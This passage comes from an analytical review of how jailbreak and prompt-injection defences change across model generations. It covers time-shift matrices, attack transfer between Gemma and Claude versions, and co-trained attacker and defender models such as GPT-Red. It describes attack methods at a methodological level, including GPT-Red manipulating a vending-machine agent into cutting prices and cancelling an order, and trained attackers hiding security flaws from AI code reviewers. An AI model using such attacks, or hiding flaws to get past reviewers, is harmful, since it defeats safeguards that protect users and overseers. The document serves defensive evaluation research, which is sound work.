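The institute's account does not describe any attempt to hold the testers' skills or tools constant. Davies's team was improving, so the fortyfold figure may understate the gain. The tools have also changed since. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. None of the red-team posts the institute had listed by November 23, 2026 has a title suggesting updated figures on expert time.

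A newer figure, from OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, is six hours. The institute's testers spent that long developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. This is probably the six-hour jailbreak that The Star reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

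Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, about two months after its release. Their 1,500 fixed attacks produced no universal jailbreak in any area, including hacking, where an expert who could adapt had found one in six hours. The two results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had changed the safeguards in between and the two groups used different requests. Still, a large set of fixed attacks can miss a weakness that a skilled person can find in a working day.

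OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on those tests, but the figures don't measure how long a determined expert would need to find an attack outside them.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues come closer to holding the attacker constant. Their price estimates assume a program that combines 67 known techniques at random until one combination works on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in some area. Because the program doesn't learn, a higher price means a harder target. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, puts the price for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,000, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5. The prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's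 software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

The study also shows how much skill can matter when the tools and the target stay the same. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 (about 6 percent) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. An experienced red teamer then built 500 combinations from the same techniques, and 385 (77 percent) worked, a rate about 12 times as high. If a testing team's skill grew by even a fraction of that between two models, the hours it spent on each would depend as much on the team's skill as on the defenses.

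The price's main weakness is that the program is not adaptive. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that search against a live model because running them across so many attacks and requests would cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The price is therefore least informative for the models with the best scores.

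### Hours in a matrix

An adaptive test estimates how a model would fare against the strongest attackers available now. Strictly, it gives only a lower bound on the danger, because a better attacker may exist whom nobody recruited. A time-shift matrix answers a different question, and its cells can hold hours of expert work just as well as success rates. In this made-up example, each cell is the typical time that a team needs to find a universal jailbreak:

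| | 2025 defender | 2026 defender |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 attackers | 7 hours | 42 hours |
| 2026 attackers | 1 hour | 6 hours |

The 2026 model takes either team six times as long to break as the 2025 model does, but the 2026 team works seven times as fast as the 2025 team. Tests at release would therefore show the time to break falling from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026, which a reader could mistake for a decline in defenses. If the 2026 team had also needed six hours to break the 2025 model, the release tests would have given the same results, but the defenders would have made no progress.

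Nobody can bring back the 2025 team to fill in the 42-hour cell, but the bottom row is enough to measure the defenders' gain. The testers should be people who haven't attacked the 2025 model before, since anyone who has may remember how they did it. That would make the old model look weaker and the new one's improvement look larger.

### Are old attackers worth testing?

Good results against the attackers of 2024 are no reason to trust a model in 2026, because criminals can now use newer methods. Nasr and colleagues observe that new attacks often break most easily the very defenses that stop nearly every attack in public benchmarks. Someone who accepts the principle behind adaptive testing might therefore object that old attackers have no bearing on security, and they would be right about the security of any one model.

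The case for adaptive attackers is weaker when the aim is to find out how defenses are changing. If experts break every model, a report that they broke the latest one doesn't show whether an old weakness has returned, even though they could in principle use any old attack they know about. Re-running old attacks can show this, as it did when GPT-4 lost its resistance to GPTFuzz in April 2024. It also shows what unskilled people can do. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching online.

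Known attacks can also show that a fix covers only one kind of request, provided testers try them on several kinds. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. For chemical, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and hacking requests, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The count of zero universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may be too low. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it had missed 33 percent of the successful jailbreaks on biological requests. If those misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, one that worked on every request would score only 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count as universal. The same judge did find ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the number probably did fall.

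At least one developer uses both kinds of attacker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes testing the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then running new rounds with the company's latest automated attackers. It concludes that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't mention whether OpenAI also ran those latest attackers on Sol, which would show how much of its original resistance Sol retained as attacks improved.

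## What happens when attacks made for one model generation are tried on the others?

Attacks made for one generation of Google's Gemma models rarely work on older or newer ones. They succeed 12 to 34 percent of the time against the generation they were made for and 1 to 8 percent of the time against the others. The pond-mud parasites also did best against hosts of their own time. But the method used to make the Gemma attacks would produce this pattern even if attackers and developers had never responded to each other.

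### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for jailbreaks against Gemma 1, 2, 3 and 4, then tried the jailbreaks found for each generation on the others. Gemma's weights are open, so the old models are still available to test.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for a varied collection of good solutions instead of a single best one. It sorts candidate prompts into niches by their characteristics and keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each. It makes new candidates by varying the prompts it has kept. Each run tried 10,000 candidates, in 50 batches of 200, and the prompts left at the end formed that run's archive. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviors.

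Mitra ran the search three times per generation with different random seeds, then replayed every archive on every other generation. An attack counted as a success only if a small judge model (8 billion parameters) classified the response as both non-refusing and harmful. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target | Attacks evolved against this target | Prompts without any search |
|---|---|---|
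| Gemma 1 | 21.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3 | 4.6 |

When Mitra replayed the archives on other generations, they succeeded between 1.4 and 7.9 percent of the time. Gemma 4 resisted them best, at 1.4 to 2.8 percent. The search had made prompts roughly three to four times as effective against their own target, but on other generations they did about as well as prompts without any search, or worse. (The two sets contain different mixes of prompts, so this comparison is rough.)

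Gemma 3 was the easiest generation to attack with or without the MAP-Elites search, so its high rate is less likely to be an artifact of that search. The topics on which the models were weakest also changed between generations. For cybercrime, attacks succeeded between 47 and 83 percent of the time in the first three generations and 2 percent of the time in Gemma 4. Gemma 4 has the best overall score, but attacks seeking misinformation succeeded against it 53 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for Gemma 2 and 80 percent for Gemma 3.

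### A correction to the scoring

These figures come from the second version of the paper, which Mitra posted in November 2026. The first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026), counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that measure, attacks succeeded 45.5 percent of the time against Gemma 2, 68.7 percent against Gemma 3 and 33.9 percent against Gemma 4. The correction lowered all three rates but didn't change their order.

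The old count overstated harmful success by two to three times when attacks were run on the model they were made for, and by six to 16 times when they were run on another generation. In the first version, attacks made for other generations seemed to work on Gemma 3 about two-thirds as often as attacks made for it. In the second version, they work less than a quarter as often. This is probably because a prompt tuned to one model can get another model to comply without producing anything harmful.

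For cybercrime, the first version reported success rates near 100 percent in every generation, including Gemma 4, where the corrected rate is 2 percent. Apparently, Gemma 4 answered almost all of these prompts, but very few of its answers were harmful. GPT-5's longer replies caused a similar problem for the annotators comparing it with GPT-4o.

The first version also concluded that Gemma 4's safety gains extended to attacks evolved against earlier models, because only 14 to 18 percent of attacks transferred to it, compared with 44 to 46 percent for Gemma 3. After the correction, attacks rarely transfer to any generation, so Gemma 4 stands out much less.

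### Does the peak mean a cycle?

Mitra's results can be laid out as a time-shift matrix, with archives in rows and models in columns. As it did for *Daphnia*, success peaks on the diagonal, where each archive is tried on the model it evolved against. The archive evolved against Gemma 4 doesn't do well on Gemma 1, 2 and 3, although it would in an arms race.

Fluctuating selection could produce that peak, but at some longer time shift it should also make old attacks work again, as in the second made-up matrix. None of Mitra's replayed attacks came close to their original success, though four generations may be too few to cover a cycle. A bigger obstacle is that Mitra evolved the attacks after Google had released the models, so Google can't have been responding to them.

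Selection alone could have created at least part of the peak. Each archive holds the prompts that scored best on one model, and some may have scored well by luck. Suppose every candidate has a 5 percent chance of success on any model, and the search tries 100 candidates in each niche and keeps one that worked. About 99 percent of niches will end up with a prompt that worked once, but when retried, those prompts will succeed only 5 percent of the time on any model, including their original target. If the tester uses the original scores for the diagonal and new responses for the other cells, the matrix will have a large peak even though no attack suits one model better than another.

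Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, avoided this by splitting their samples. They collected 20 responses to each prompt from every model, used half to choose the prompts that worked best on a model, and scored the model on the other half. Scoring Mitra's archives on fresh responses would likewise remove the luck, but not the real advantage of having searched for one model's weaknesses, so the diagonal would still measure a different kind of attack from the rest of the matrix.

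Even a peak that survives this check may not come from coevolution. Chang and colleagues took 25 sets of training data and used three models trained from scratch on each, with different random seeds. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models. They compared how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Failure rates correlated at 0.984 between two copies of the same original model. The correlation was 0.811 between models trained separately on the same data, only slightly higher than the 0.779 between models trained on different data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in only 27 percent of separately trained pairs.

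Nobody attacked these models between training runs. If Google had made Gemma 3 by retraining Gemma 2 on the same data, some attacks would probably have stopped working. But Chang and colleagues found a small effect. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, the rate of non-refusal was only about 7 percent lower for a separately trained model, while attacks evolved against Gemma 3 lost more than 75 percent of their success on other generations. The comparison is loose, because Chang and colleagues used public prompts that nobody had tuned to their models, and they counted non-refusals, the measure that had hidden most of the drop in Mitra's first version.

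Other attacks show no such peak. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used a multi-turn method called SpeakEasy to make attacks on several models, and found no notable gap between attacks made on the model being tested and those made on other models. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, reports that prompts from PAIR and two other methods succeeded more often, on average, on new targets than on the models they were made for. *REPRO* (2026) observes that attacks found for Grok-2 often work on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, but it did not measure how often.

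*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that transfer depends on how strong a jailbreak is on its original target and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Low transfer between Gemma generations could therefore mean that the models represent text very differently, or that the search found attacks that barely worked on their original targets. In either case, a different attack method could produce a different pattern in the matrix for the same four models.

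### Attackers without ancestors

Later parasites in the pond descended from earlier ones, but each of Mitra's searches started afresh with the same algorithm. The search against Gemma 4 therefore used nothing from the attacks on Gemma 1, 2 and 3. Its archive is a "future" attacker for Gemma 1 only because it was developed against a later model, and there was no reason to expect its attacks to be more effective. Attackers who build on earlier discoveries might have produced an arms race, but this experiment did not include any.

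The lack of a lineage does make the diagonal more useful than usual. Every generation faced the same attack procedure with the same budget, so the diagonal can be read like a row with a constant attacker. The attack success rates of 21.3, 19.0, 33.7 and 12.3 percent show that Gemma's resistance to this procedure barely changed, then fell sharply, and then rose above its original level. They don't show whether attackers were improving.

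A researcher could create a lineage by starting the search against Gemma 2 from the archive evolved against Gemma 1, using the result to start the search against Gemma 3, and so on, saving a copy of the archive at each step. If the final archive succeeded against Gemma 1 more often than the first archive did, the attackers would have made lasting gains. Also running the original searches, which start from scratch, would show how much of the gain came from inheriting earlier attacks.

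MAP-Elites would need to score prompts on older models as well as the newest one, because it discards a prompt when another scores better in the same niche. If it scored them only on the newest model, it would gradually lose attacks that worked on older ones, and the results could look like a cycle that human attackers, who keep their old prompts, would never go through.

Researchers have built lineages in simpler settings. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used self-play to evolve programs that fight each other in the game Core War, so the objective kept changing. But inheritance may not always be necessary. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) evolved both sides of a simulated game and held tournaments between generations. The results sometimes resembled an arms race, and starting each generation from scratch made evolution more open-ended. Attackers that start from scratch can presumably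 still improve if their opponents become more demanding, but Mitra's low transfer rates suggest that this didn't happen with Gemma.

### Size, seeds and judges

The generations also differ in size, from 7 billion parameters for Gemma 1 to 31 billion for Gemma 4. Size might therefore explain part of Gemma 4's better resistance and some of the failure to transfer. But a difference in size doesn't always prevent transfer. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), an attacker learned which known jailbreaks to choose by practicing on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, then succeeded about 82 percent of the time on the 27-billion-parameter version. It may have done so well because it transferred a way of choosing jailbreaks rather than finished prompts.

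All three Gemma 3 runs had higher success rates than any Gemma 2 run, but three runs per generation are too few to establish statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and only two of them separate the groups completely, one in each direction. The smallest p-value an exact two-sided test can give is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. A fourth run on each model would have lowered the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03. The first version of the paper reported p = 0.030 from a bootstrap, which resamples the data and is unreliable with so few runs. The second version makes no significance claims and describes the result as directional.

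More runs would not show how much the results depend on the particular model Google trained. Chang and colleagues found that a single model's average vulnerability had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of the average for models trained on the same data. If Gemma varied by the same amount, the difference between two generations would have a standard error of about 4.9 points. The 14.7-point rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would still be about three times that, but the 6.7-point gap between Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 could easily be chance. The models in that study had only 1 billion parameters, so this is a rough guide. This variation matters only for judging Google's methods, since a person using Gemma 3 gets the more vulnerable model either way.

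The judging is the weakest part of the study. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also found harm in 74 percent of the responses that the small judge had called harmful, but the two judges' overall agreement on harm was only κ = 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the small judge had called half the audited responses harmful, these figures would mean the larger judge found harm in 59 percent of the responses the small judge had called harmless. Missed harm would matter most for the replayed attacks, because the small judge flagged so few of them. Mitra also cautions that attacks optimized for harmful success alone might have different rates.

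### Three Claude models, attacked separately

A study of three Claude models found a similar rise and fall, but it did not replay attacks made for one model on the others. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), led by Nicola Franco at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's AI Security Lab, first covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The lab later added Fable 5.1 and scored all three models with a stricter panel, which counted a response as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

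The experiment used two kinds of attack, TAP and PAP, against each of the three models on the same 7,826 harmful requests, for 15,652 attempts per model. TAP is the tree search described earlier. PAP rewrites a request once using a persuasive technique, such as an appeal to authority, and doesn't adapt to the model's reply. Results are given as percentages.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
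| Both attacks | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| TAP | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| PAP | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Only the rates on the two shared kinds of attack are comparable, because Opus 4.8 also faced two other kinds, for about 67,000 attempts in all. The study's total counts of harmful responses, 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1, therefore don't show that the two models are equally weak. The rates also depend on the panel of judges. Under the original rule, which required two of three judges to agree, the rates on the shared attacks were 7.59 percent for Opus 4.8 and 3.32 percent for Fable 5. Fable 5 is strongest however many of the five judges must agree, but Fable 5.1 does worse than Opus 4.8 only if at least three must agree.

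The most useful comparison is the rise from 2.72 to 8.19 percent between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because Fable 5.1, whose system card is dated September 1, is a true successor to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are not successive generations in the way that Gemma's models are. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) dates that model to May 28, 2026, and Fable 5, the first general release from a more capable class, followed on June 9, too soon after to show a trend.

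Some of that rise may come from filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, separate classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and normally pass them to Opus 4.8, so a test of "Fable 5" could test both models. The results suggest that most of the lab's flagged requests were blocked rather than passed on. Fable 5 answered only 56 percent of attempts, and TAP succeeded on 0.6 percent of cybersecurity requests, compared with 11.4 percent when Opus 4.8 itself was tested.

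Fable 5.1 answered 76 percent of attempts. Anthropic had described Fable 5's safeguards as stricter than ideal and planned to reduce false alarms, so some of the drop in resistance may result from reducing over-refusal. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show this. Among answered attempts, the two Fable models differ only modestly under TAP, but PAP succeeds about 14 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Blocking a harmful request is still a successful defense, so the rates for all attempts better measure what an attacker can get.

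The attacker changed as well, which is the Red Queen problem again. The lab attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with prompts written by a version of Qwen3-32B whose refusals had been removed, and Fable 5.1 with prompts from a similarly altered version of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B.

The lab argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both kinds of attack about equally, whereas most of the rise was in PAP. But better writing could matter more for PAP, which gets only one try, than for TAP, which gets several and can make up for a clumsy first prompt. TAP's success on child-safety requests also fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent, which is firmer evidence because a stronger attacker would not explain it. The defenses had therefore probably changed in at least one area, but the size of the overall regression is uncertain. Running the newer attacker on Fable 5 would help determine that size, but the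 lab has not done so.

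## Do attackers and defenders trained against each other keep improving?

Attackers and defenders trained against each other improve in the few runs where researchers saved versions of both and tested them against opponents from different points in training. It is less clear whether they keep improving, because the runs are short and the defenders' gains often shrink against attackers from outside the training.

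This kind of training has three features that the Gemma experiment lacked: each attacker is developed from an earlier one, each defender learns from the attacks it has faced, and researchers can save copies of both, called checkpoints, as often as they like. A time-shift experiment can then cover hours of training instead of years of model releases.

### Testing against ancestors

In *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied the Red Queen problem in computer simulations of pursuers and evaders that evolved together. A pursuer's score depended on how well the evaders of its own generation escaped, so pursuers could improve while their scores stayed flat or fell. To detect such improvement, Cliff and Miller saved the best individuals from every generation and tested them against opponents from earlier generations, a method they called "current individual versus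 ancestral opponent". In a time-shift matrix, testing attackers against ancestral defenders fills in the cells that have positive time shifts, and testing defenders against ancestral attackers fills in the negative ones.

Reward and loss, the usual training statistics for language models, have the same weakness as the pursuers' scores because here both depend on the current opponent. *Peer Pressure* warns that a defender's reward keeps rising after the attacker stops improving, so a rising reward may reflect a stalled attacker rather than real progress. A flat win rate is also ambiguous, since both sides may be improving or neither may be.

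Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means also doing better against earlier ones, and global progress means also doing better against new ones. They reported that no earlier experiments had shown long-term global progress. Most often, similar strategies disappeared and returned in cycles. Tests against saved checkpoints can show historical progress, but testing for global progress requires opponents from outside the run.

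### Part of a jailbreak matrix

*Peer Pressure* reports some cells of a time-shift matrix for jailbreaks, which pairs attackers and defenders from different stages of training. The attackers rewrite harmful requests as jailbreaks, and the defenders are guards that filter prompts before they reach a fixed target model. The table gives the percentage of the attackers' prompts that got past the guard and led to a harmful answer.

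| | Guard at 25% of training | Guard at 50% | Final guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at 25% of training | – | – | 5.1 |
| Attacker at 50% | – | – | 6.4 |
| Final attacker | 38.2 | 31.5 | 9.3 |

The guards improved against a fixed attacker (bottom row), and the attackers improved against a fixed guard (last column). The attackers' success rate against guards from the same point in training averaged 11 percent, with no significant trend. This resembles the first made-up matrix, where equal progress on both sides left the diagonal flat.

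The paper concludes that the final guard had not forgotten older tactics, because the older attackers did worse against it than the final attacker did. But that comparison shows only that the older attackers were weaker. If the guard from 25 percent of the way through training had held the attacker from the same point to 3 percent, the final guard's 5.1 percent would mean it had lost some resistance to that attacker. The result for that earlier pairing, which is missing from the top-left cell, would settle the question.

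The same method produced a fuller matrix for computer code, where attackers hid security flaws in code changes and defenders reviewed the changes. The attackers' evasion rate against current reviewers averaged 14 percent and showed no trend over 1,000 training steps. Their evasion rate against the original reviewers rose from 19 to 37 percent. The reviewers' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62 to 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

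### Stronger attackers at OpenAI

OpenAI has applied the idea on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacking model of the same name that specializes in prompt injection. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

In each round of training, the defender gets an ordinary task, such as searching the web. The attacker gets a goal, such as stealing simulated private data, and may edit one thing the defender will read, such as a search result. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules. The attacker earns a reward if its final attack works, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. The training process then updates both models.

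In smaller experiments with this method, the researchers saved attackers and defenders at successive points in training and tested each saved attacker against each saved defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, including the later ones. This improvement was hard to see in the attackers' success rate during training, because the rate fell whenever the defender learned to block a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another.

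That result is about attackers, because it compares different attackers against the same defenders. Tests of GPT-Red also suggest that its skills carry over to new settings. On ten data-theft tasks it had not trained on, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 model made similar progress at first, but only GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

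Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest and GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded more often than the contestants had. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

### Stronger defenders at OpenAI

Wallace and colleagues measured the defenders by running a fixed attacker, GPT-Red, on each model from GPT-5.3 onward in the same contest scenarios. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every generation, to below 4 percent for GPT-5.6. They also took stored attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on models up to GPT-5.2. These attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models.

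Comparing GPT-5.6 with its predecessors probably exaggerates its progress. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against past models, up to GPT-5.5, but not against GPT-5.6, which it then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Both differences make GPT-5.6 look stronger in the comparison. The earlier models from GPT-5.2 onward were also trained on automated attacks, but from weaker versions of GPT-Red.

The researchers kept some attacks out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. They also excluded some datasets and all agentic coding, where the model works on software with little supervision, from training. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks. Resistance to one kind of direct prompt injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent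 for GPT-5.6. These results show that the gains extended beyond the exact prompts in training, but nearly all the attacks still came from OpenAI's own attackers.

All these figures for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injection. GPT-Red also practiced some jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues list them among the areas where it had less training. Progress on prompt injection may not carry over to jailbreaks. A model can learn to distrust any instruction in a web page or an email. But a jailbreak comes from the user, whose instructions the model is normally supposed to follow, so the model has to judge whether the request itself is harmful.

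OpenAI's later comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol covered jailbreaks, but it can't isolate the effect of training against an attacker because the two models may differ in many other ways.

### Freezing one side

*CoDeL* also includes a prompt injection run in which only the defender can change. In the two runs described earlier, the attacker is a search program that uses a language model to write planted instructions. It records what has worked and favors attacks that the defender takes longer to reveal. All figures are ASRs in percent.

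| What changed during training | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender | 29.4 | 3.2 in the tenth round |
| Defender only | 40.4 | 4.5 within three rounds, then 0 |
| Attacker only | 27.3 | 66.2 |

In the paper's final evaluation on AgentDojo, the benchmark described earlier, a defender trained against a fixed attacker had an ASR of 9.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for the one trained against a changing attacker. The first defender's ASR had fallen fastest during training and reached zero, but it faced only AgentDojo's standard set of attacks, so it had a limited collection of prompts to learn.

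The attacker could find better attacks when the defender was fixed, which makes it less likely that the two-sided run ended at 3.2 percent just because the attacker was too weak. Without a reward for delayed effects, its attack success rate against the fixed defender leveled off at about 51 percent instead of reaching 66. An attacker's apparent limit can therefore come from its training goal as well as from the strength of the defense.

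OpenAI found a similar benefit from attackers that learn. In its smaller experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a fixed one, even when the fixed attacker could query the defender and revise its attacks.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) trained one model to rewrite harmful requests as jailbreaks and another to refuse them, updating one model at a time. They also trained a defender against a fixed attacker. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the defender trained against the fixed attacker had a lower ASR (12.7 percent) than the one trained against the learning attacker (19.8 percent). But it answered only 81 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, an over-refusal test, compared with 94.5 percent for the other defender. The main benefit of a learning attacker in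 this comparison was less over-refusal, which a matrix of ASRs alone would not show.

### Forgetting and going in circles

An attacker that trains against a single defender may learn little beyond that defender's weaknesses. When Wallace and colleagues trained only the attacker, it mainly got better at beating the defender it faced and did worse against others. Training against one defender also tended to narrow the attacker's range of strategies, even when the defender was learning too. Training against several defenders helped. An early version of GPT-Red that trained against nine fixed models found different attacks for different models, though many of these attacks failed on the other models.

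A defender has a similar problem if its attackers stop using an old method. Resisting that method no longer affects its training reward, so later updates can weaken its resistance. The search program in *CoDeL* gradually gives lower priority to attacks that the defender has learned to reject. This makes sense for finding new weaknesses, but it makes the program slower to detect an old one that returns. Testing each new defender against saved attackers would catch such a regression.

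Another remedy is to keep training against old opponents. *Digital Red Queen* tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model proposed changes to programs, and a search kept the programs that did best against the winners of earlier rounds. The researchers varied how many past winners each new program faced, from only the latest to all of them.

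Three programs form a cycle when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Programs that trained against the full history of winners formed 77 percent fewer cycles than programs that trained against only the latest winner. But at every history length, including the shortest, later programs beat or tied a larger share of human-written programs they had never faced, so a lineage can contain cycles and still improve overall.

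Some cycles may also be noise. If three programs are equally good and luck decides each match, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so chance alone would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. *Peer Pressure* had a related problem with its code reviewers. The researchers considered counting the pairs in which neither reviewer was better against every attacker, since many such pairs might indicate specialization. But random variation alone would make about 14 of the 15 pairs look that way, so the count couldn't show whether the reviewers had specialized.

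The Core War programs also changed less each round as training went on. This is partly a result of the method, because a new opponent matters less when a program already has to face many old ones. Keeping all the old opponents protects against forgetting, but it may also reduce how much each new threat affects training.

### When training settles down

Wen and colleagues paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training and tested them on 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early on and the defenders adapted quickly, after which the attackers struggled to find better attacks. The researchers interpret this as the two sides reaching an equilibrium.

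They also prove that a certain kind of equilibrium would be safe. Let r(a, d) be the defender's reward for giving response d to prompt a, and call a response safe if its reward is at least zero. Assume that every prompt has some safe response available, such as a refusal. At this equilibrium, the defender always gives a response with the highest possible reward, d*, so:

r(a, d*) ≥ r(a, refusal) ≥ 0

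The proof that every response is safe makes a strong assumption, that the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never tries. But training rewards the defender only on prompts it encounters. If the attacker stops finding new attacks, both sides can stop changing while the defender remains vulnerable to prompts the attacker never tried.

This seems to be what happened. The table shows ASRs, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B before and after training with this method. GCG, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN are the automated attacks mentioned earlier, and AutoDAN-Turbo is a version of AutoDAN that builds its own collection of strategies.

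| Attack | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks in WildGuardTest | 36.5 | 2.3 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 24.4 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 54.7 |
| Conversations of several turns | 94.9 | 85.4 |

Training made the model more resistant to every attack, but the attack success rate fell by 94 percent on the fixed prompts and by only 10 percent in the longer conversations. A model that still fails this often is far from the equilibrium in the proof, even if its performance against its training partner has stabilized.

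Part of the difference comes from how the tests define success. The test with longer conversations tried ten strategies per harmful request and counted the request as broken if any of them worked. The success rate for individual strategies fell from 50.7 to 43.0 percent, which is still a small relative reduction of 15 percent.

The WildGuardTest result may also look better than it should, because the same model, Qwen3Guard, supplied the training reward and judged the responses on that test. A defender can learn to produce answers that Qwen3Guard rates as safe but another judge would rate as harmful. GPT-4o was the judge for the five automated attacks in the table, so the gains on those attacks don't depend on Qwen3Guard's ratings.

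### Attackers from outside

Other studies also found smaller gains against outside attackers. The attacker that trained with the *CoDeL* defender succeeded only 3.2 percent of the time in the last round. Two outside programs that adapt their prompt injections to the defense succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 percent of the time, so the training curve made the defender look safer than it was. It still did better than the other defenses, the best of which had attack success rates of about 19 and 17 percent in the same two tests.

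Testing a guard against the attacker it trained with can exaggerate its advantage over other guards, as happened with the jailbreak guard from *Peer Pressure*. The final attacker succeeded 9.3 percent of the time against this guard and 27.8 percent against WildGuard, an outside guard, a threefold difference. On the ready-made prompts in WildGuardTest, which neither side had trained on, the rates were 4.6 and 8.9 percent, about a twofold difference. The new guard had presumably learned habits of its own attacker that other attackers don't share.

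Outside defenders are just as useful for testing attackers. The attackers in *Peer Pressure* succeeded against WildGuard 12.4 percent of the time before training against the guards and 27.8 percent afterwards. WildGuard had not changed and was not part of the training, so the attackers had learned something more general than how to beat the guards they trained against.

The human-written programs played this role in *Digital Red Queen*, and they revealed a weakness that the training scores would have hidden. In one experiment, the researchers evolved a separate program to beat each of 294 human programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96 percent of the human ones, but an average evolved program beat or tied only 28 percent, because most had specialized in their own opponent. Likewise, a large collection of jailbreaks could break almost every model even if no single jailbreak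 in it worked on many models.

However, a fixed set of outside attacks can't show further improvement once a model resists all of them. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest on GPT-5.6 and corrected one grading error, they found that none had succeeded. The same attacks could still reveal a regression in a later model.

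## How should a time-shift test of jailbreak defenses be designed and analyzed?

A good test pairs attackers from several dates with defenders from several dates and estimates each side's progress from the success rates of all the pairings. The statistics are fairly simple, but it is hard to keep everything except the dates the same, and an unfamiliar system prompt or a poor judge can change a success rate by more than years of progress would.

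### Saving the defenders

Testers should start by saving each defender as its users had it, with its weights, filters, system prompt, sampling settings and software versions.

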